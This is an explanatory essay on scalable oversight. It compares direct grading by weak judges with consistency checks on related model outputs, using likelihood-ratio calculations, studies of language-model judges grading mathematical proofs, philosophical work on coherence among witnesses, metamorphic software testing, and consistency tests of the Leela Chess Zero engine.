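# Grading one answer or checking several for consistency: when a weak judge does better with related outputs

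## Background: what a weak judge can and cannot see

A weak judge is a person or model that evaluates outputs on tasks it could not do reliably itself. Suppose that, months before a football World Cup, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning. Hardly anyone could say whether 50% is right. Asked separately, the model gives Argentina a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, the opening round that eliminates some of the teams. Anyone can see that the two forecasts can't both be right, because a team has to get past the group stage to win the World Cup, so the second probability must be at least as large as the first.

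The example is slightly adapted from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). Because the two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the judge cannot tell which. If the second forecast had been 60%, the judge would have found no inconsistency, though both forecasts might still have been far off.

The ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. A teacher marking an exam usually has it. Nobody has it in advance for a forecast, and even afterwards a single tournament does little to show whether 50% was the right number. Direct grading means judging one output by itself, as right or wrong or with a score, without a reference answer. A consistency check tests whether two or more related outputs can all be correct, given a rule linking the correct answers (here, that winning implies getting past the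 group stage). A set of outputs that fails the check is a violation.

This matters for AI because models are increasingly more capable than the people and systems that check them. "Scalable oversight" is research into how to supervise such models accurately. Experiments often use a weaker language model in place of the human judge, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) does, so much of what researchers know about weak judges comes from studying models.

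### Four procedures that answer different questions

People often run four procedures together, because each of them involves more than one answer.

| Procedure | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Can these outputs all be correct together? | A 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage cannot both be right. |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two outputs is better? | A judge reads two proofs of the same theorem and prefers the one with fewer gaps. |
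| Agreement | How often do answers to the same question come out the same? | In eight runs out of ten, a model dates a manuscript to the 1480s. |
| Peer prediction | How much does this answer help an observer predict what other respondents say? | One summary of a contract mentions an 18-month time limit, and an observer who reads it can better guess what the other summaries contain. |

Judging which output is better, whether outputs are consistent, and whether they are correct can give different results. Two proofs of a false theorem are both wrong, but one may still be better, and a judge who prefers it has made no mistake. That preference, or a ranking built from many of them, does not show whether either proof holds. Answers that do not match word for word may still be compatible, as "before 1500" and "the 1480s" can both be true of one manuscript. Ten runs that all give the 1480s match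 completely, but they are all wrong if the manuscript dates from the 1520s. When two or more outputs make the same mistake, it is called a shared error, and no amount of agreement among them will reveal it.

Agreement and peer prediction are the easiest pair to confuse. Every summary of a contract might state that the document sets out the duties of both parties. The summaries then agree completely on that point, but the observer expected it before reading any of them, so seeing it in one summary barely helps predict the others. The 18-month limit is specific enough to help, but it would help just as much if every model had misread the clause in the same way. None of the four procedures checks answers against the ground truth, so each can give wrong answers a good score.

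### Why a grade fails when the judge is weak

A judge grading a single answer without a reference may already know the correct answer, work it out and compare, or check the reasoning for a step that fails. A weak judge often can do none of these, so it has to rely on whether the answer is fluent, confident, and roughly what one would expect. A capable system's wrong answers have these qualities too, so the judge gives right and wrong answers much the same verdict, which provides almost no information about whether an answer is correct.

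A judge can sometimes grade an answer to a problem it couldn't solve. Someone who can't finish a hard sudoku can still check a completed grid in a minute. Direct grading fails when checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

Krumdick and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge answers to questions they can and cannot answer themselves. They wrote 160 business and finance questions with the help of domain experts and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test for chatbots. Six language models answered all 200. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers against a human-written solution, and the team dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. They graded single answers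 and also picked the correct answer from pairs that contained exactly one. They did this with the human-written solution as a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with no reference. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the team could sort the questions by whether a given judge had got them right.

On questions that a judge had answered correctly, the human reference generally made little difference. On questions the judge had got wrong, it made a great deal. Krumdick and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for luck:

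κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement with the analysts and p_e is the rate expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives 0. When GPT-4o picked from pairs using its own answer as the reference, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.14, close to guessing, on the questions it could not answer. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this drop, because there are few such questions for a judge that does well on the benchmark.

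The 0.14 doesn't cleanly measure judging without a reference, because a judge's own wrong answer misleads it. But when the two strongest judges had no reference, their performance also depended on whether they could answer the question themselves. The figure comes from comparing pairs of answers, so asking which of two answers is better doesn't by itself make up for what the judge doesn't know.

Other conditions in the experiment suggest that what matters is whether the reference is correct. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with a human reference than the much larger GPT-4o could without one. When the team gave judges references edited to be wrong, the judges marked many correct answers as incorrect. References taken at random from other questions did not have this effect. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for these MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

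### Model judges and mathematical proofs

The models in that experiment are old, and most of the questions came from one field. Work from 2026 tests stronger judges on mathematical proofs, which are harder to grade than final answers because a flawed argument can still end in a correct conclusion.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, matched particular deductions in the marking scheme. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements far more than small ones. Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No model judge reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even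 when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best judge reached 0.53, because it had to derive a solution before grading against it.

The sample is small, at 48 solutions, and the exact levels will become outdated because stronger models have come out since. Averaged over the models, the solution and marking scheme raised agreement by only 0.06, and some of the smaller judges did worse with them. These judges tended to award most of the points on each line of the scheme, apparently because its wording anchored them.

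Two papers that have one dataset in common give a clearer idea of how much a reference proof can help. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models olympiad-level proofs without a reference and asked whether each was correct. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A coin toss would score 50%. The results ran from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, supplied a correct proof alongside each candidate, and cheap and expensive judges then scored about the same. The open model GPT-OSS-120B matched human pass/fail decisions on 85.1% of 200 proofs, averaged over four runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched them on 85.5%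 in its one run, at about a hundred times the price. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%. Grayzel's explanation is that a judge with a reference has less to work out for itself. That seems right, though the two papers used different measures and pass marks, and neither ran the same judges with and without the reference.

Naik and colleagues also read flawed proofs that judges had accepted. In some cases the judge had repeated the faulty step and approved it. In others it had supplied the missing argument itself, then credited the proof with it. Both mistakes tend to make the judge too lenient. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same tendency on MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on mathematics. When MathArena's three model judges come within a point of one another, the platform uses the lowest of the three scores, and people still reviewed every solution by hand for the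 2026 USA olympiad.

Some of these failures come from poor instructions rather than ignorance. Naik and colleagues ran an automated search for better instructions and found 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. For 137 of 140 known errors, at least one of these prompts led the model to identify the error, so it had more of the necessary ability than its ordinary verdicts suggested. But a judge without the answer can't tell which of its 12 verdicts to believe, and with some prompts the model wrongly rejected correct proofs at rates of up to 37.3%. Combining verdicts from another set of prompts by vote struck a better balance between catching errors and accepting correct proofs, and raised one small model's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the datasets.

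Even with a reference solution, a judge can grade poorly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four model judges grade 224 exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric. The best judge gave the same score as the expert on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two points or more on over a quarter. A second human grader matched the expert on 82% of a sample of 50. The judges did better on solutions to the same problems written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, matched the expert on 67.6% of those but only 37.7% of the students' answers. These models can easily do high-school mathematics, so they seem to lack familiarity with the ways students go wrong.

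For questions at the frontier of knowledge, there may be no answer key to give the judge. In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test built from lemmas in research-level mathematics, expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and upheld between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model had written the proofs.

A weak judge's errors can be corrected statistically, using a small sample of answers that experts have labelled. Dorner et al. proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such correction can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. The savings they measured in practice were even smaller.

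## Deciding whether a consistency check will tell you more than a grade

A judge who can run only one test on an answer should choose the one whose verdict will shift the odds the most. The likelihood ratio measures that shift. It is the probability of the verdict when the answer is right divided by its probability when the answer is wrong. The judge multiplies the starting odds that the answer is right by this ratio to get the new odds. If half of a model's answers are right, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a verdict with a ratio of 3 moves them to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the answer is right. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

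### What a grade is worth

Let t be the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is t/f for an acceptance and (1 − t)/(1 − f) for a rejection. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human-labelled answers to estimate t and 1 − f, which it calls sensitivity and specificity.

For a judge with t = 0.7 and f = 0.5, acceptance has a ratio of 1.4, which raises an even chance to 58%. Rejection has a ratio of 0.6, which lowers an even chance to 38%. The judge's grades are therefore only slightly useful.

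Raising t alone doesn't help much. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers but also 75% of wrong ones, its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.27. Language-model judges tend towards this pattern, which *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls "agreeableness bias". A rejection from the same judge is more informative. Its ratio is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, which lowers an even chance that the answer is right to 17%. Both ratios are worth calculating, because a judge's rejections can be useful even when its acceptances tell you little.

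### What agreement is worth

Suppose the judge now gets a second answer to the same question, from another model or another run, and checks only whether the two match. Let a be the chance that they match when the original is right, and s the chance that they match when the original is wrong. If the judge never misreads a pair, a match has a ratio of a/s and a mismatch has a ratio of (1 − a)/(1 − s).

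The method is attractive because these ratios don't depend on the judge's knowledge of the subject. They depend on how often the second answer is right and whether wrong answers tend to be the same. Suppose the second answer is right 60% of the time, whether or not the original is, and otherwise is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers. It will then repeat any particular wrong answer 4% of the time, so a = 0.6, s = 0.04 and the ratio for a match is 15. If there is only one likely wrong answer, s rises to 0.4 and the ratio falls to 1.5, even though the second answer is just as accurate.

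Real judges do misread pairs. Let h be the chance that the judge says "consistent" when the pair is consistent, and g the chance that it says so when the pair is not. A right answer can get the verdict "consistent" in two ways: the second answer matches and the judge sees it (ah), or the second answer doesn't match and the judge misses the conflict ((1 − a)g). The same holds for a wrong answer, with s in place of a. The ratio for "consistent" is therefore

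(ah + (1 − a)g) / (sh + (1 − s)g)

The ratio for "inconsistent" is (1 − top) / (1 − bottom). Both formulas assume the judge misreads pairs equally often whether the original answer is right or wrong.

With h = 0.95 and g = 0.1, the numerator is 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. The denominator is 0.038 + 0.096 = 0.134 at s = 0.04 and 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44 at s = 0.4. The table compares the results with the grade, assuming an even chance beforehand that the answer is right.

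| Test | Ratio if the verdict is favourable | Ratio if it is unfavourable | Chance the answer is right after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade (t = 0.7, f = 0.5) | 1.40 | 0.60 | 58% or 38% |
| Check, s = 0.04 | 4.55 | 0.45 | 82% or 31% |
| Check, s = 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 58% or 41% |

When wrong answers scatter, the check wins easily. When they pile up on one mistake, it loses to a grade that was barely worth having. To find the break-even point, set the ratio for "consistent" equal to t/f and solve for s. A verdict of "consistent" beats an acceptance when

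s < ((f/t)(ah + (1 − a)g) − g) / (h − g)

which comes to about 0.395 here. The same exercise for the unfavourable verdicts gives a lower threshold, about 0.29. Between the two thresholds, the check is the better way to find answers to rely on, and the grade is the better way to find answers to throw out.

Of these quantities, people are most likely to guess s wrong, because they may calculate it as though the two sources erred independently. In one comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three model judges repeated another judge's wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent.

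A judge with time for both tests can combine them. If the grade and the second answer are independent given whether the original answer is right, their likelihood ratios multiply. An acceptance plus a "consistent" at s = 0.04 then gives a combined ratio of about 6.4, which raises a 50% chance that the original answer is right to 86%. But a wrong answer plausible enough to mislead a second model may well mislead the judge too, and multiplying then overstates the evidence.

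The calculation also covers related answers to different questions. In that case, a and s are the chances that the second answer is compatible with the original under the rule that links them. If the rule is loose, passing the check is weak evidence that an answer is right, but failing it can still reveal a fault. For example, winning the World Cup implies getting past the group stage, but most bad pairs of forecasts also satisfy that rule. If 95% of right forecasts and 90% of wrong ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a forecast is right by only 1.06, while a failure halves them (0.05/0.1 = 0.5).

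### A yes/no question and its negation

Yes/no questions are the simplest case. If you ask a model whether a contract was signed before 2020 and then, separately, whether it was signed in 2020 or later, the correct answers must be opposite. Anyone can see that two yeses or two noes are inconsistent without seeing the contract.

Suppose the model gets each question wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent. A pair fails when exactly one answer is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The other 68% of pairs pass. These include pairs with two right answers (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and pairs with two wrong answers (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which pass because two wrong answers to opposite questions are also opposite. The error rate among passing pairs is therefore 0.04/0.68, or 5.9%. The ratio gives the same result. With a = 0.8 and s = 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds that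 the answers are right by 4, raising them from 4:1 to 16:1.

Now suppose the errors always occur together, perhaps because the model uses the same wrong date to answer both questions. Every pair passes, but the error rate among passing pairs is still 20%, so the judge learns nothing from the check.

Most cases fall in between. If each answer is still wrong 20% of the time and c is the chance that both are wrong, then 2(0.2 − c) of the pairs fail, and the error rate among the pairs that pass is c/(0.6 + 2c). At c = 0.1, a fifth of the pairs fail and 12.5% of the passing pairs are wrong. At c = 0, the two answers are never both wrong, so 40% of the pairs fail and every passing pair is right. A model that says yes whenever it is unsure comes close to this, since it will say yes to both questions and get exactly one of them wrong. The negation check is very good at catching that fault but can't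 catch a mistaken belief.

A low failure rate on a consistency check may mean that the model rarely errs, or that its errors rarely make its answers inconsistent with each other. The judge can't distinguish between these cases from the failure rate alone.

A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong, either. If each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, 32% of pairs fail, with one right answer in each. A failure raises each answer's chance of being wrong from 20% to 50%, but it leaves the question unresolved. Unequal error rates help a little. If the original answer is wrong 10% of the time and the second answer 30% of the time, independently, 34% of pairs fail, and the original is wrong in only about a fifth of those. A judge who knows the two rates can reasonably keep the original answer, but learning them requires evidence from outside the pair.

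### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have argued about this calculation for decades, mostly with witnesses in place of models. In 1946 C. I. Lewis asked readers to imagine several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, but Lewis argued that their agreement confirms it strongly, because a false witness has a vast number of false stories to choose from and several are very unlikely to choose the same one by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the passage and describes the dispute that followed.

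The effect can be strong. Suppose there are 1,001 possible stories, all equally likely in advance, and two witnesses who each tell the truth one time in ten and otherwise pick a false story at random. A story told by one witness has a 10% chance of being true. If the other witness independently tells the same story, the chance rises to about 92%. Here a is only 0.1, but s is 0.0009.

Lewis required that the witnesses be independent and that each report have some credibility of its own, however slight. Without independence, he argued, unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement" (quoted in Olsson, 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). Laurence BonJour rejected the credibility condition in 1985. He was then defending coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together rather than by resting on a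 foundation, and needed agreement to create credibility where there had been none. He held that enough agreement among independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

BonJour was wrong on the usual reading of "independent", which is that once it is fixed whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't change the chance of another's. A report with no credibility is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so even a thousand such reports have a combined ratio of 1 and provide no evidence. Michael Huemer published a version of this argument in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different but related facts. Agreement can be strong evidence if each report is even slightly credible. Ten independent reports with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined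 ratio of about 58, and twenty have one of more than 3,000.

Huemer (2011) later offered the coherentist a reply in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, pointing out that the argument doesn't need an assumption as strong as independence, which was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other. Even when each report is worthless on its own, agreement supports a claim if, after one witness has asserted it, the other is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. In the notation used here, this condition is a > s.

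Two reports that are each worthless alone can together support a claim, but the same assumptions can make two silences support it too. Suppose each of two witnesses asserts the claim half the time, whether or not it is true, so neither report alone is evidence. Suppose also that when one witness asserts it, the other does too 90% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Both then assert it 45% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of the claim. Both also stay silent 45% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false, so their silence supports the claim just as strongly, which no coherentist wants.

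Huemer's remedy is to redefine what makes a lone report worthless. The original definition required that one witness's assertion, considered by itself, leave the claim's probability unchanged. Huemer requires this only when the other witness does not assert the claim. A probability distribution can satisfy both this condition and a > s without the odd result about silence. It is still hard to say why a > s should hold for sources with no credibility. In an earlier review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) had already remarked that this assumption is no easier to justify than independence and individual credibility together.

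### Two impossibility results

A judge who ranks several sets of outputs by coherence may be wrong to trust the most coherent one, even when the sources are independent and somewhat credible. Philosophers call a measure of coherence "truth conducive" if a more coherent set is always more likely to be true as a whole, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2003 that no such measure exists, and Olsson published a different proof in 2005.

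The version in Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, needs only two sets of three claims. Independent sources, all equally reliable, report the claims. Bovens and Hartmann define x as the chance of a report when the claim is false divided by its chance when the claim is true, which is the likelihood ratio upside down, and they set reliability at r = 1 − x. If w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the prior chances that exactly none, one, two or three of the claims are false, then the chance that all three are true, given the reports, is

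w₀ / (w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³)

For set A the four chances are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55. For set B they are 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05. Before any reports, both sets have a 5% chance of being wholly true. After reports from highly reliable sources (r = 0.9), set B is more likely to be wholly true, at 65% against 61% for set A, but with less reliable sources (r = 0.5), set A is more likely to be, at 17% against 15%.

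In the formula, two false claims require two mistaken reports, which reliable sources rarely make. At r = 0.9 the main danger is therefore a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. At r = 0.5 two mistakes are common enough that set B, with its 70% chance of two false claims, does worse. A measure of coherence depends only on the claims and their prior probabilities, so it ranks the two sets the same way however reliable the sources are. If it ranks one set above the other, it will be wrong at one of the two reliabilities.

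Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could escape this example by scoring the two sets equally. Olsson's own theorem uses an even plainer case, two independent witnesses who assert exactly the same thing. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability r, or guesses, and a guesser asserts the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability p. After both have asserted it, the chance that it is true is

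(p + r(1 − p))² / (p + r²(1 − p))

When witnesses agree, the claim that was less likely beforehand often becomes the more likely one, because agreement on something improbable is also evidence that the witnesses are not guessing. For example, if the witnesses' reliability r is 0.1, agreement raises a claim with a prior of 10% to 33% and one with a prior of 30% to 45%, so the second claim stays ahead. If r is 0.5, agreement raises them to 93% and 89%, and the order reverses. Any consistency measure that scores these two cases of perfect agreement differently will therefore rank them wrongly for some value of r. Only a measure that gives every perfect agreement the same score avoids this problem, but it can't show which agreement to trust more.

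Huemer lists four assumptions behind Olsson's theorem. The first is that each source has some credibility. The second is that the sources are independent of each other, given whether the claim is true. The third is that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the sources report. The fourth is that "other things being equal" means holding fixed everything that is independent of coherence, which in Olsson's view does not include the prior probability of the claims. Bovens and Hartmann also hold fixed the prior probability that all the claims are true.

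Critics have attacked most of these assumptions. One witness who says the same thing twice produces the same contents as two witnesses who say it once each, yet only the two witnesses seem to show coherence in the relevant sense. Huemer concludes that coherence must depend partly on where the reports come from. He also argues for holding fixed the prior probability of each claim, which would block the proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this strategy can go too far, because if enough is held fixed, coherence becomes truth conducive by definition. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the idea that any two sets can always be ranked by coherence.

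Others accept the theorems and make a weaker claim for coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) generated random sets of two to seven claims and tested how well several measures of coherence separated the wholly true sets from the rest. All the measures did better than chance. However, because false stories can also be highly coherent, the simulation applied a version of Lewis's credibility condition by ensuring that a true piece of evidence supported every claim.

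Agreement can still be useful evidence. In Olsson's own example, it raised the probability of both claims by a lot. But the theorems show that the contents of the answers alone can't establish how likely they are to be true. A judge who finds one set of outputs more coherent than another still needs some idea of how reliable the sources are before concluding that that set is more likely to be right.

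### When to choose the check

The errors have to differ, meaning that s must be well below a. This is more likely when a question is open and has many possible wrong answers, or when the second answer comes from different evidence or a different method. It is less likely with more copies of the same system. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 or higher between votes in juries of identical Qwen3 models.

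The relation between the answers also has to be easier to check than the answers themselves. Suppose the judge is no better at comparing two answers than at grading one, so that h = 0.7 and g = 0.5. Even with s at 0.04, a verdict of "consistent" is then worth only 1.22, less than the grade's 1.4. Whenever h = t and g = f, no values of a and s will make the check better than the grade. Two dates are easy to compare, but two long proofs that reach the same theorem by different routes may take as much skill to compare as to verify.

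Overlooking real conflicts hurts the check more than seeing false ones. In the case where the check scored 4.6, raising g from 0.1 to 0.3, so that the judge overlooks more real conflicts, lowers the score to 2.1. Lowering h from 0.95 to 0.8, so that the judge sees more conflicts that aren't there, lowers it only to 4.1. When errors scatter, most wrong answers come with a second answer that contradicts them, and a judge who overlooks the contradiction misses that evidence of a mistake. Instructions to a judge should therefore guard mainly against explaining conflicts away.

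Finally, each answer needs to be somewhat reliable on its own. If only 5% of the original answers are right, a check that multiplies the odds by 4.6 raises the chance to just 19%. The second answer can be wrong most of the time, as Lewis's witnesses were, provided it is right more often than it repeats any given mistake. That condition may fail when a misconception is popular. If the second answer matches a right answer 20% of the time and repeats the misconception 60% of the time, agreement divides the odds that the original answer is right by three.

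## Writing rules that related answers must obey

A judge can rarely change how a system errs, but can choose the rule that its answers have to satisfy. Fluri and colleagues, from whom the World Cup example comes, give such rules a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs to a model and y₁, …, yₙ the correct answers, which nobody needs to know. A rule pairs a relation P among the inputs with a relation Q among the correct answers:

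P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

In the World Cup example, P is the fact that a team can't win without getting past the group stage, and Q is the requirement that its probability of winning be no higher than its probability of getting past the group stage. The judge finds inputs that satisfy P, collects the model's outputs and checks whether they satisfy Q. A single failure proves the model has made an error, but passes prove very little, because the model might still fail on inputs the judge hasn't tried.

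The judge has to be right that the inputs satisfy P, that the outputs break Q, and that P implies Q. A mistake about any of these can produce a false alarm.

It also matters which output the rule constrains. In a post about their work, Fluri and colleagues advise against comparing the moves that a chess engine recommends. Two engines can easily pick the same move even if they evaluate the position very differently, and a tiny change in evaluation can switch an engine between two equally good moves. The engine's estimated probability of winning is better to compare because it can take many values, so two unrelated estimates will seldom match by chance.

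### Where the method comes from

Long before language models existed, software testers often had to test programs without an "oracle", their term for whatever tells them the right output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to do this. The tester takes an input that the program seems to have handled correctly and derives new inputs whose outputs must have a known relation to the original output.

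Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back must be the same length. And for any point along the route, the shortest distance to that point plus the shortest distance from there to the end must equal the total. Chen and colleagues planted an error in a standard route-finding algorithm and showed that either check would expose it.

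Another example is a program that solves systems of equations, again with a planted error. Given three equations, the program returned the correct solution. When the testers swapped two of the equations, which can't change the solution, the program reported that there was none. A perfect grader would have found nothing wrong with the first answer, but the check caught the fault in the program. So a violation can be a good reason to distrust a system even when the answer that prompted the check was right.

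Chen and colleagues chose each new input to expose a likely mistake. A common mistake in programs that search a sorted list by repeatedly halving it is to skip an entry next to where the list is split. If such a program correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the tester should next ask for its neighbors, 18 and 40. A judge of language models can also start from the ways those models tend to fail.

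### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule is that two inputs with the same meaning should get the same answer. A forecaster should give one probability for "Will the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports fall below 50% by 2035?", however the question is worded. The hard part is making sure the meaning is the same. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases and removed the invalid ones by hand, yet one of their printed examples looks invalid. The original question is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, while a supposed paraphrase is about at least 100 casualties. Casualties usually include the wounded, so a model would be right to give the second question a higher probability.

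For forecasts, the negation rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The opposite has to cover every remaining case. The opposite of "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" must include an even split, which is possible with 100 seats, so "Will under half be women?" is too narrow. Fluri and colleagues correctly ask about "less than or equal to half".

Some quantities can move in only one direction over time. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall, so a forecast for 2032 shouldn't be lower than the same model's forecast for 2028. The men's 100-metre world record shouldn't rise, but it can if officials annul a record, as they did in 1989 with Ben Johnson's time of 9.83 seconds after he admitted to doping. A judge can still use the rule, but should read the model's explanation before calling a rising forecast an error.

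The last kind of rule compares a case with a version that is clearly better or worse. For example, a longer criminal record shouldn't make it easier for a defendant to get bail. Rules of this kind are easy to overstate. Under one rule for testing chess engines, replacing a player's rook with a queen can only improve that player's position, since a queen can make every move a rook can and more. But a queen sometimes stalemates the opponent, leaving them no legal move and making the game a draw, in a position where a rook would have won.

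Rules can also link three or more answers, as the laws of probability do. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that checks forecasts against rules of this kind.

### Strict rules and looser ones

Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real error. These rules miss many errors. A judge can catch more with rules that only usually hold, but then someone has to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

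Tests based on these rules can produce many false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a project that collected 191 rules for language tasks and turned 36 of them into automatic tests. The team ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The models failed 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% on some rules. The team checked 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. Because the average is a poor guide to any particular rule, a judge should check a sample of violations from each rule before relying on that rule.

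Some of the false alarms came from doubtful inputs and others from faulty comparison of the outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), which analyses the same project's violations, gives examples of both. One rule required replacing keywords with unrelated terms, but software can't reliably decide which words are key or which terms are unrelated. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the automatic similarity score used to compare the answers.

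Running a test again doesn't separate real errors from false alarms. When the team repeated tests ten times, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. False alarms can recur because a paraphrase that changes the meaning will change it every time.

False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a looser rule flags 20% of the sets that contain an error and 2% of the sets with no errors. If 10% of all sets contain an error, the rule correctly flags 2% of all sets and wrongly flags 1.8%, so nearly half of its alarms are false. If the model improves and only 1% of sets contain an error, the rule correctly flags 0.2% and wrongly flags 1.98%, so 91% of its alarms are false.

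Fluri and colleagues expect that judges will need looser rules as errors become rarer, with people or trusted models checking what the rules flag. They may be right, since a strict rule might then find nothing. But the arithmetic shows that this checking will take up more and more of the work, and a weak judge may be unable to tell real errors from false alarms when the rule depends on subtle points of meaning. Sometimes a judge can avoid this problem by asking a different question that has a strict rule.

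### A chess engine that contradicts itself

Chess is a good test of the approach because engines play far better than people and the rules impose strict relations that a beginner can check. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win).

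They tested four rules:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the engine's own best move should leave its rating of the position roughly the same.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange positions, and the turn to move passes to the other side as well, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
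- **Board transformation.** In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.

For the first three rules they used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in real games, so for the fourth rule they generated 200,000 at random, giving both players the same four pieces. They compared each one with several rotated or reflected versions and recorded the largest gap. The table gives the share of positions where Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

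| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large gaps were rare, but board transformations produced about 180 gaps larger than 0.5, which is a quarter of the whole scale. In the worst examples that Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or mirroring the board changed the player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

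The differences between the rows don't show which rule is best at finding errors. Board transformations have the highest rates, but that test used constructed positions unlike the games Leela learned from and had several chances to find a gap in each. Mirroring has the lowest, probably because engines of Leela's type encode the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for a mirrored position as for the original. If so, Leela passes this check because of that encoding, and passing is only weak evidence of the quality of its ratings.

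By default, Leela examined 400 search nodes, or points in its tree of possible continuations. One reader of the post by Fluri and colleagues objected that such a short search might not be superhuman, but withdrew the objection after talking to one of them. Fluri and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2021 version of Leela had a rating of about 3,000 with only 100 nodes; no human has reached 2,900.

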